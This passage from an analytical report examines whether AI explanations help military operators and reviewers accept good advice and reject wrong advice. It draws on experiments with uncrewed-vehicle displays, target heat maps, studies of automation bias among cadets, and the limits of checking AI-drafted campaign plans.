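Many of these experiments use a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted it from a psychological theory of situation awareness in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. The theory divides awareness into three steps, which are noticing what is in a situation, understanding what those things mean together, and judging what will happen next. The model applies the same steps to what an operator needs to know about a machine.

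Level 1 covers the machine's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind that action and the constraints the software took into account. Level 3 covers the expected result, including the chance of success and how uncertain the forecast is.

For the uncrewed vehicle taking ammunition to a platoon along a dry river bed, the three levels might look like this:

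| Level | Question | Possible display |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the vehicle doing? | Its position, speed, fuel and destination, with the proposed route as a dashed line that turns solid once the operator approves it |
| 2 | Why? | The banks hide it from an enemy position on the ridge, and the road bridge is too weak to carry it |
| 3 | What will happen, and how certain is that? | Arrival in 18 minutes, give or take five, because the latest rain report is six hours old |

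The dashed line comes from a real prototype for controlling uncrewed vehicles. Chen and colleagues also describe displays for the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot. Its designers used map icons to mark hazards, such as rough ground where the robot might overheat, and places where it needs more information, such as whether it will have a radio signal. A similar icon on the river bed could mark a bend that the vehicle's sensors can't see past, and the operator could send a small drone ahead to look.

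An operator supervising several vehicles needs to compare them quickly. One proposed display makes a vehicle's icon larger if it will arrive sooner and more solid if it has the right equipment. The operator can then see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and the expected result, rather than all three levels. That would make the display quicker to read, but it would leave out level 2, which is the most likely to reveal a mistaken assumption. If the software rejected the bridge because of an old survey, for example, only level 2 would show this.

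Chen and colleagues don't expect greater transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that a system is unreliable, people should trust it less.

### The early experiments

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence or what the commander wanted.

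As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the software more, and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response times did not increase, which is encouraging because earlier research had found that people took longer and worked harder when they had more to read. Three of the people who developed the transparency model, including Chen, also worked on this experiment, so it was important for other researchers to repeat it.

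*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports similar results from user tests of two interfaces, one for the infantry robot and one for managing several vehicles. As transparency increased, people and software performed better together, and the participants' trust matched the software's abilities more closely.

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed the early studies for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Information about the software's reasoning generally improved performance, but in two experiments further information made it worse.

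The results were least consistent for information about uncertainty. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty. In another experiment in the review, showing the software's reasoning raised trust, but showing uncertainty did not. Its participants also understood the situation better when they saw reasons and predicted outcomes, but this benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle management interface, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable even though operators performed better.

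### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), which describes a later Australian experiment, reported separately how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice. The participants were 131 undergraduates with an average age of 20. Each completed 200 missions, choosing the better of two vehicles to send to a search area. The vehicles differed in arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. The importance of these qualities varied between missions, and conditions along the way, such as rain, could change a vehicle's scores.

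The software recommended one of two vehicles, and the student had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. The recommendation was wrong in a quarter of the missions. The researchers had warned the students that the software was "only reasonably reliable".

For half of the missions, the display showed only how much importance the software gave to each quality, which is roughly level 1. For the other half, it covered all three levels by showing which conditions the software had taken into account, how much it had added or subtracted for each, and the scores it expected as a result. In addition, 67 of the students saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report were:

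| Measure | Brief display | Full display | Brief display with confidence | Full display with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 85% | 91% | 87% | 91% |
| Bad advice rejected | 72% | 73% | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 11.4 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The full display helped people accept good advice but barely changed how often they rejected bad advice. For students who saw no confidence ratings, 100 missions included 75 good recommendations and 25 bad ones. They accepted about 68 of the good ones with the full display and 64 with the brief display. They rejected about 18 of the bad ones with either display.

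The result is disappointing because the full display contained evidence of every mistake. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. If it had miscalculated the effect of the rain, the graph showed the wrong number. The explanations were faithful, but the students still failed to reject about a quarter of the bad recommendations.

The students became better at telling good advice from bad, which should have led them to reject more bad advice. But they also became more willing to agree with the software, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they would have rejected about six more of every 100 bad recommendations if their willingness to agree had stayed the same.

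The students also rated the software as more trustworthy with the full display, although it was right exactly as often as with the brief one. They didn't necessarily trust it too much, since they may have trusted it too little with the brief display. But the full display affected their attitude to all of the advice, which is the problem with explanations that only raise or lower trust.

In practice missions without advice, the students chose the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time and took about 14 seconds. With advice and the brief display, they were right in 82 to 83 per cent of missions, counting good and bad advice together. With the full display, they were right in 86 to 87 per cent. The advice saved time but seems to have added little accuracy unless the students could see the reasons for it. The comparison is only approximate, because the practice missions came first and the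 students may have improved with experience.

### When the software is usually right

Other experiments have found a similar pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues describe two earlier studies from their group in which fuller explanations improved accuracy but also made people more likely to agree with the software. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more information rejected bad advice less often and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Reviews of the wider research are more positive, finding that greater transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without slowing people down or increasing their workload.

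The effect may depend on how often the software is wrong. In a 2023 experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues also describe, Gegoff and colleagues told people beforehand how reliable the software was. Greater transparency helped people reject bad advice when the software was less reliable. It didn't help when the software was more reliable, possibly because people examined the information less carefully.

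Armed forces should want software that is wrong much less often than one time in four, but people may pay the least attention to explanations from software that is nearly always right. An operator who has approved 200 good routes in a row has little reason to study the next one closely.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would pay more attention if the software gave them information but left the choice to them. Participants again chose the best vehicle for each mission. Some received no additional information, others a medium amount and others a lot. Everyone completed missions both with and without recommendations. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

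People chose faster and more accurately when they had recommendations, but they became worse at judging whether the information on the display was accurate. They seemed to examine it more closely when they had to make the choice themselves. The additional information made decisions faster and reduced workload, but it significantly improved people's choices only when it came with a recommendation, so removing the recommendations wasn't a solution.

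A force might therefore show operators the software's recommendations for most routes but withhold them at first for the most dangerous ones. If a route passes through a village, for example, the operator could look at the map and sensor data and make a provisional choice before seeing the recommendation. This would take longer, and the experiment did not test it.

People can also question the software before a mission. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives the example of a wheeled rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. If the rover changes its route, an operator can ask why and learn that its sensors detected an obstacle. The software can also supply a picture of the obstacle so the operator can check. A safety inspector can ask why the rover can't go to a particular place. The software then tries out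 the instruction without moving the rover and reports, for instance, that the place is too close to a drum of waste.

A military operator could use the second kind of question to find out whether a vehicle would ever drive through a school playground, and would have plenty of time to read the answer. But Luckcuck and colleagues have not tested this design with users, and it depends on a planner that follows explicit rules. The planner's records can show that it changed course because of an obstacle, but they can't show why a neural network mistook a shadow for an obstacle.

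### Is stated confidence as useful as reasons?

In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence was less useful than reasons. Students who saw confidence ratings were no more accurate overall than those who didn't, and their decision times, workload and trust were about the same.

They did pay attention to the ratings. When the rating was "somewhat" confident, they accepted 87 per cent of the good advice and rejected 74 per cent of the bad. When it was "highly" confident, they accepted 91 per cent of the good advice but rejected only 64 per cent of the bad. The ratings made them more cautious about some recommendations and less about others, so they gained nothing overall. A fuller explanation didn't stop people from relying too much on the software when it was wrong but rated "highly" confident.

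The ratings were accurate. "Highly confident" advice was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60 per cent of the time. But a student who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have been right only 40 per cent of the time. Students could use the ratings to decide which recommendations to check more carefully, but not to identify what was wrong with them.

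Stated confidence can be more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so rejecting all of it was a good strategy. Pilots who saw the system's confidence in each recommendation relied less on bad advice than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. However, some pilots in the first group rejected every low-confidence recommendation, including the good ones.

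Confidence ratings might also help more when people are busy. Tatasciore and colleagues note that graded alarms, which show how likely a problem is, have worked better than on-off alarms when participants had a second task.

Showing which pieces of information are uncertain may be even more useful. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a planning display marked each source of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability. When the work became more demanding, people with these markings maintained their performance better than people without them. In a study of air traffic control, a graphical display of the uncertainty in the data worked better than a single probability, even when the probability came with the reasoning behind it.

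If the operator of the vehicle in the river bed sees only "80 per cent confident", they have nothing in particular to check. A red mark beside the six-hour-old rain report shows both uncertainty and a reason for it, so the operator knows to get a newer report.

### The DARPA programme

Researchers were already running experiments like these when DARPA began its explainable AI programme in 2016. The programme brought together several projects that aimed to replace "black box" systems with ones that people could understand and manage. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a paper for India's Observer Research Foundation, describes how the programme encouraged wider research.

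According to Mohan, evaluations of the DARPA projects showed that the mental effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse. Users therefore needed training to understand the explanations, as well as software that could produce them.

This seems to conflict with the Australian experiment, in which the full display reduced workload. The tasks may account for the difference. The Australian students had to combine several numbers, and the full display did much of the arithmetic for them. An explanation of why a neural network recognised a truck doesn't necessarily save the user any work, and it may give them one more thing to interpret.

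Other countries started similar projects. In 2020, the Swedish Defence Research Agency began work to help military users understand how AI systems behave and to help developers find faults before deployment. By 2022, several governments had committed to explainable military AI, but Mohan found no one monitoring their progress.

Australia's defence ministry funded experiments in which an AI planning agent helped people allocate resources. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, people performed better and trusted the agent more when its recommendations came with explanations. The summary does not report results separately for good and bad advice, so people could have improved mainly by accepting more good recommendations, as in the vehicle experiment.

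### From students in a laboratory to soldiers under fire

The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment worked at a single screen, had no other tasks and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for doing well. After every mission, they also found out whether they and the software had been right. A soldier may never learn that a rejected route was safe, which would make it harder to discover when the software tends to fail.

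Soldiers may also have much less time. Suppose one operator supervises 20 vehicles and each needs a decision every five minutes. The operator then has 15 seconds per decision, only about four seconds more than the students took with the full display. In those 15 seconds, the operator must also listen to the radio, watch for threats and remember what the other 19 vehicles are doing.

*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a design for managing several drones from the cockpit of a fighter jet. A pilot doing this would need to understand the drones' plans while flying in combat.

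On the other hand, soldiers have training and experience that students lack, and they may check more carefully when their own lives depend on the result. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear plant control and ship navigation, have generally found that transparency helps. But experts often watch a system and step in when necessary, rather than accepting or rejecting one recommendation at a time. Tatasciore and colleagues also urge caution about adding transparency to tasks that require urgent decisions.

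The exact percentages from the laboratory therefore probably won't apply in combat. The finding that explanations help people use good advice is more likely to hold, since it has appeared in several kinds of work. The tendency to agree too readily may also carry over, and it could be stronger in combat if soldiers are tired or have no time to check. None of these experiments put people under fire, so they can't show how much stronger it would be.

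None of them measured harm to civilians either. In the Australian experiment, the best vehicle was the one with the best combination of speed, concealment and fuel use, so a route through a crowded market could have counted as correct.

The scoring also counted all mistakes equally. For a real vehicle, rejecting a safe route might delay the ammunition by ten minutes, while accepting a dangerous one might kill someone. The full display mostly prevented the first kind of mistake. A platoon waiting for ammunition would value that, but this result gives little reason to expect fewer civilian casualties.

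The usual advice on display design could hide the danger to civilians. Chen and colleagues recommend giving the chance that a mission will succeed instead of the chance that it will fail, because people tend to take greater risks when they think about losses. But a vehicle can deliver its ammunition on time and still run over a child on the way. A 95 per cent chance of success may therefore not account for the danger to civilians, and the operator would need a separate estimate of that danger.

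Researchers could measure this with small changes to the existing experiments. They could place civilians along some of the simulated routes, leave a few of those civilians off the vehicle's map, and count how many civilians the vehicle would have hit on the routes that participants approved.

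## Do explanations help people reject a wrong target?

In the vehicle experiments, explanations mostly helped people accept good advice. A reviewer of target nominations needs more help rejecting bad advice, because approving a wrong target can kill civilians. For targets that software finds in images, the explanation usually suggested is a saliency map, or heat map. The arguments for and against these maps rely mostly on single examples. Researchers have also run experiments on AI advice about the use of force, but the advice came without reasons.

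### A fishing boat in the periscope

HENSOLDT, a military sensor maker, and Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, give a detailed example in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). They imagine a submarine on a surveillance mission, where an attack is possible but unlikely. A camera on its mast scans the sea in every direction, and software draws a box around each vessel and labels it civilian or military.

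The software labels two of the three vessels in view as civilian but can't classify the third as civilian or military. A warning on the officer's screen shows the scores for both labels and the danger of choosing wrongly. If the officer mistakes a military vessel for a civilian one, it may attack the submarine, while the opposite mistake may lead the submarine to attack civilians.

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB use a photograph of a whaling ship to show how existing methods could do this. One model finds the vessels and crops the image around each. A second model, trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships, scores the crop for each class. The highest score was 28 per cent for "training ship", which they treat as a more or less civilian class. "Patrol boat", a military class, came next with 20 per cent.

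To make the heat maps, they used a method called RISE, which doesn't need access to the model's weights:

1. The software makes many copies of the image and hides random patches in each copy.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the score for one label, such as "patrol boat".
3. For each pixel, it averages the scores of the copies in which that pixel was visible.
4. It colours the pixels with the highest averages as the most important.

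Suppose copies that show the ship's bow average a "patrol boat" score of 0.16, and copies that show the stern average 0.09. The bow will look hotter than the stern on the map. The software can repeat the calculation with the "training ship" scores to produce a second map.

In the whaling example, the map for the military label highlights an object on the bow, while the map for the civilian label highlights the rigging. The imaginary officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon, and concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat. The officer then orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision.

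The map helped by directing the officer to the bow, but the officer also had to know what a harpoon looks like. An officer who mistook the harpoon for a gun might have looked at the same map and become more confident that the boat was military. Another officer might have zoomed in on the bow without a map. The example can't show how often either would happen, because HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB specially chose the photograph and don't describe a trial with real officers.

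Together, "training ship" and "patrol boat" account for 48 per cent, which leaves 52 per cent for the other 18 classes. If most of those are warships, the military classes could have a much higher total score than the civilian ones, even though the top class is roughly civilian. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB also suggest that the training data may not have included any whaling ships. Both leading labels were wrong, so the most useful information for the officer was that no class had a high score.

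The mistake would have been harder to catch if a harpoon had pushed the score for "patrol boat" to 80 per cent. The officer would probably have received a military label with no warning, and would have had less reason to open the heat maps. Reviewers need the most help with mistakes like this one, where the score is high and nothing on the screen looks unusual.

### The husky and the flute

Wood argues against short explanations with a less encouraging example, Cynthia Rudin's pair of nearly identical heat maps made from a picture of a Siberian husky. One map highlights the parts of the picture that support the label "Siberian husky", and the other highlights the parts that support "transverse flute".

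Both maps may be faithful. A classifier scores every label on its list, however absurd, and software can make a map for any of them. The map doesn't show what pattern the model found in the highlighted parts, or why that pattern should count as evidence of a flute.

The error is harmless here because nobody would mistake a husky for a flute, but it would be harder to notice in an aerial photograph of the suspected ammunition warehouse. A map for "ammunition store" might highlight the loading bay, which looks like a sensible reason for the label, but a map for "furniture depot" might highlight it too. A reviewer who saw only the first map might feel reassured, and would need to see both to realise that the loading bay doesn't help to tell the two apart.

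The periscope maps were useful because the map for the wrong label differed from the map for the right one. Developers could check how often this happens by comparing the two maps for each of the model's known mistakes. If the maps clearly differed in only 30 of 200 mistakes, comparing them could help reviewers with at most 15 per cent of such errors. That would still be useful, but a force shouldn't rely on it as its main safeguard.

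### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how easily people change their minds when a machine disagrees. Participants played the role of someone deciding on drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

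After participants answered, a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants didn't know the robot's advice was random, and they never found out whether they or the robot had been right.

| Result | Laboratory experiment, 135 people | Online experiment, 423 people |
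|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

People were less likely to follow the advice over their own first answer if that answer had been right, so they were still thinking for themselves. They were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. But these tendencies weren't strong enough to stop advice that contained no information from making them less accurate.

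The robot's humanlike manner made little difference in the online experiment. People reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. Targeting software that shows only a label might therefore be almost as influential as a talking robot.

Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. The participants also had good reason to feel unsure, since they couldn't check the images again after they disappeared. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent. A reviewer who can reopen the image, and has time to, is in a better position.

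An Australian project suggests that people rely less on AI when they can see clearly themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues had participants decide whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labelled objects. In fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels had no significant effect. A label such as "vehicle" is neither an explanation nor a recommendation to shoot.

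### What cadets do with advice

Soldiers might resist bad advice better than the general public. The evidence starts with *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. An AI system or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the opinion was right.

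People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure influence rather than error. Still, they suggest that a short introduction to AI could make reviewers more trusting without making them better at noticing mistakes.

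Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets changed their answers about half as often, in 6.5 per cent of cases against 11.6 per cent. The paper's summary table gives higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and suggest that military education may be part of the reason.

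Another possible reason is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds without advice, they were right 77 per cent of the time. The civilians were right 52 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing, so they had little to lose by taking advice. The two groups also took part in different years, 2022 and 2025.

The cadets changed their answers more often when a note said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it said testing was still going on (4.6 per cent). The note could not help them recognise a wrong answer, because the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the note said. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, and relying more on a better-tested adviser would be sensible outside an experiment.

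*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a Belgian experiment with harder choices. In it, 36 cadets and officers acted as drone operators, with either 15 or 4 seconds for each decision. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in others an attack could harm civilians, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

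Participants attacked in about 96 per cent of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that clearly didn't, and 60 per cent of the difficult ones. Salatino and colleagues report that the AI advice had no significant effect on these rates. Participants did feel less responsible when they had advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69 with advice and 75 without it. The shorter time limit also lowered the rating, from 73 to 71. These changes are small, and feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean making a worse decision. The difficult scenarios had no agreed right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether people accepted wrong advice.

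Soldiers' stated views of AI may be a poor guide to how they respond to it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of US military cadets, one cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of the cadets moved towards the adviser's view of a moral dilemma, whether the adviser was a robot or a person. Most of them changed their view again when a later recommendation stressed the protection of civilians. The arguments may have persuaded them, or they may have followed whichever advice came last.

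These experiments give good reason to worry that people accept wrong advice about using force, particularly when they are unsure. But none of them compared AI advice that came with an explanation to the same advice without one, so they don't show whether an explanation would help.

### Experiments that did test explanations

The direct comparisons come mainly from civilian tasks, and two of the best known seem to disagree.

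In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Showing the evidence for the two most likely answers also brought no clear gain in accuracy.

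In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked participants to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, people accepted wrong answers less often if they were given an explanation that was easy to check. Much of this benefit disappeared when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow.

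An explanation is probably more likely to help people reject a wrong answer if they can use it to check that answer. Someone who sees a route drawn through a maze can trace it to find out whether it works. Highlighted words in a review show what affected the score, but the reader still has to judge the whole review. A heat map of a warehouse has a similar limitation. A reviewer given a list of images with their dates can open each image and check it, much as they could trace the route.

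Kahn and colleagues similarly conclude from research on automation bias that the most effective design methods encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to understand can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which designs that made people think harder reduced their overreliance on AI. Such a design might make people wait before they see a recommendation, or show it only if they ask. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

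Forcing people to think first may not be enough in targeting, however. In the drone and aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and many still abandoned it. An early answer gives the reviewer something to compare with the software's output, but the reviewer also needs evidence to settle a disagreement between the two.

Having less time makes this harder. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure worsened their performance with or without software to help them, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations.

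### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Choosing between types of explanation would be easier if developers routinely tested them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128 had tested their method on people, 0.7 per cent of the total.

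The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss any paper that reported a test with people but used none of the search terms in its abstract. An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested their methods on users. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would include such a test.

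The quality of the tests is also a problem. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some tests involved only two or three experts. Many tests asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an explanation that was obviously worse. A reviewer could find a method explainable and still approve a furniture depot as a target. Few of these tests would show how many wrong nominations people reject, which is the important result for targeting.

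### How more agreement can mean more harm

An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly, and three equally skilled teams review them. The first team gets no explanations. The second gets persuasive explanations that don't help it tell correct nominations from wrong ones, such as a heat map over the loading bay. The third gets information it can check, such as the age of the images and the most likely alternative to an ammunition store.

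| Team receives | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Total approved | Wrong targets approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 45 | 915 | 60 | 895 |
| Persuasive explanation | 25 | 18 | 957 | 75 | 907 |
| Informative explanation | 70 | 45 | 885 | 30 | 925 |

With the persuasive explanation, the team approves 27 more right targets and 15 more wrong ones than the team without explanations. Wrong approvals rise by a quarter, but the team still makes 12 more correct decisions overall. This can happen because right nominations are so common that a team that becomes a little more willing to agree gains more right targets than wrong ones. A force that measured agreement or overall accuracy would conclude that the explanation had worked.

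Compared with no explanation, the informative explanation halves the number of wrong approvals and doesn't lead people to reject any more right targets. They do reject 27 more right targets than with the persuasive explanation. Staff can often nominate those targets again with better evidence, but they can't undo a mistaken strike on a furniture depot full of workers.

Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading as the software improves. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and each team rejects the same proportions as before. The team given the persuasive explanation lets through seven or eight of the ten wrong targets, while the team given the informative one lets through three. But the first team makes about 973 correct decisions and the second about 948, so the persuasive explanation looks clearly better when judged by overall accuracy.

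A force should therefore count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. It would also need to include enough wrong nominations in the test, because with only ten, the difference between six wrong approvals and three could easily be due to chance.

### Rival labels, old images and missing evidence

No published experiment described here shows that a particular kind of explanation makes military reviewers reject more wrong targets. Indirect evidence favours giving reviewers information they can check themselves, though the evidence is stronger for some kinds of information than for others.

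Showing the age and reliability of the data has the best support, which comes from the planning display with colour-coded sources. A reviewer can also use a date without knowing how the model works. But none of these studies measured whether showing an image's date stops people from approving a wrong target.

The evidence for showing a rival classification is mixed. Showing one helped the imaginary officer in the periscope example, but the review and law school experiment found no clear gain from showing evidence for two answers. One reason may be that evidence for two labels can look the same, as in the husky example. A rival label is probably more useful when shown with features that would settle the question, as in "possible furniture depot: check for delivery vans and a shop sign".

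Showing what evidence is missing has the least direct support, although the reasons for doing it are strong. An absent symbol is easy to overlook, as the Australian vehicle experiment suggests, so a display should state a gap in words. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB imagine such a display in a second scenario, about protecting a military camp. The software detects a group of people approaching but can't determine whether they are running, playing or digging. It reports that they are too far away and that the officer needs more information. The officer points a camera at them and sees children playing.

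Software can only report the gaps its developers thought of. Developers can give it a list of sensors to check, so it can report that there is no thermal image of a warehouse. But it can't report that it has no category for whaling ships unless someone has already realised this. In the periscope example, the officer had to work out from the harpoon that the category was missing.

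## Can commanders check explanations of operational and strategic plans?

A staff officer can't check a campaign plan the way an analyst can check a claim that a warehouse holds ammunition, because the plan describes events that haven't happened yet. The analyst can look for shells, and someone may eventually find out what was inside. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, draws a similar contrast between classifiers and language models that help plan operations. Operators can, at least in principle, verify what a classifier has identified and retrain it if it was wrong.

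### Why a plan is harder to check than a label

Suppose software recommends landing troops at a small northern port and predicts that the enemy will keep its reserves in the south. That prediction could become wrong within a week if the enemy notices ships gathering and moves its reserves. People can disguise a truck to fool an image classifier, but classifying the truck doesn't change what kind of vehicle it is.

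Developers also have no labelled examples of correct plans. They can train a classifier on photographs in which people have marked the trucks, but an army carries out only one of its candidate plans and never sees how the others would have turned out. If a landing fails, for example, commanders can't be sure that an advance from the south would have succeeded.

AI advice is even harder to check when the decision is whether to go to war. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares such advice with cryptography. A navy can discover that its codes have failed when the enemy acts on its messages, but a government that strikes first because software classified troop movements as preparations for an attack will probably never know whether the attack was coming. Developers also have little data to train on, because each war involves many decisions to use force but only one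 to start it, and the enemy is usually new.

A single successful campaign is weak evidence that the software that planned it plans better than the staff. If the software's plans would succeed 70 per cent of the time and the staff's own plans 50 per cent, a success is only 1.4 times as likely with the software. Testers can gather far more evidence about an image classifier, because they can run it on 10,000 photographs in an afternoon.

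More data would not remove all of the uncertainty. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of tossing a coin thousands of times, which can show that the coin is fair but not how it will land next. The report puts questions such as what an enemy will do next in the same category.

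Staff can still check parts of a plan. The recommendation to use the northern port might include these claims:

| Claim | What the staff can do |
|---|---|
| The port can unload 2,000 tonnes a day | Count the berths and cranes, and calculate |
| Tanks can use the coast road | Survey the bridges |
| The enemy will keep its reserves in the south | Compare the claim with intelligence and past behaviour, and prepare for the opposite |
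| Taking the port early is worth leaving the capital exposed | Decide, since no data can settle it |

A single forecast, such as a 78 per cent chance of success, combines all four. If an explanation separates them, the staff can see where to spend their time, and the commander can see which decision the software has already made.

### What a chess evaluation can show

Researchers have mostly avoided these difficulties by studying games. Müller and colleagues note that work on explaining AI for strategic decisions has only recently begun and often concentrates on limited games such as chess. One study for NATO applied an attribution method called LIME to a program that evaluates chess positions. The method works roughly like this:

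1. The program scores the position, for example as 1.5 pawns in White's favour.
2. LIME makes many copies of the position and removes a random selection of pieces from each.
3. The program scores every copy.
4. LIME fits a simple formula that adds up a separate contribution from each piece, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
5. The contributions in the formula are the explanation.

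Suppose the formula gives one white knight a contribution of 4.5 pawns. Players usually value a knight at about three, so they would learn from the explanation that this knight matters more than most, perhaps because it threatens the black king. They would still have to work out the threat themselves, because LIME doesn't list the moves the program analyzed.

The simple formula only adds up separate contributions, so it also can't express "keep at least one of these". Suppose two white pieces both guard a square where Black threatens checkmate. Removing either one changes the score very little, because the other still guards the square, but removing both loses the game. Campaigns often have this structure, as when an army can survive the loss of either of two supply roads but not both.

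War plans are harder to explain than chess moves for other reasons too. Chess players see the whole board and agree on the rules, and developers can test a program's assessments over thousands of complete games. If LIME removes a knight, the program can still score the resulting position. Removing an ally from a war plan might also remove airfields, close a border and change what the enemy wants. The software would need to simulate those effects, and LIME would then be explaining the simulation, which may not resemble the war.

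### Tools that draft plans and options

Armed forces are nevertheless putting AI into planning. *Modernizing Military Decision-Making* (2025), by Quinn, Sickler and Wiltse of US European Command, describes one such effort. They point out that a strike depends on a few conditions, including legal approval and acceptable collateral damage, while an amphibious operation may depend on hundreds that affect one another. The command has moved its planning onto commercial software, mainly the Maven Smart System. It has also added AI to reassess options as information arrives, and agents to speed up actions staff have decided on in advance.

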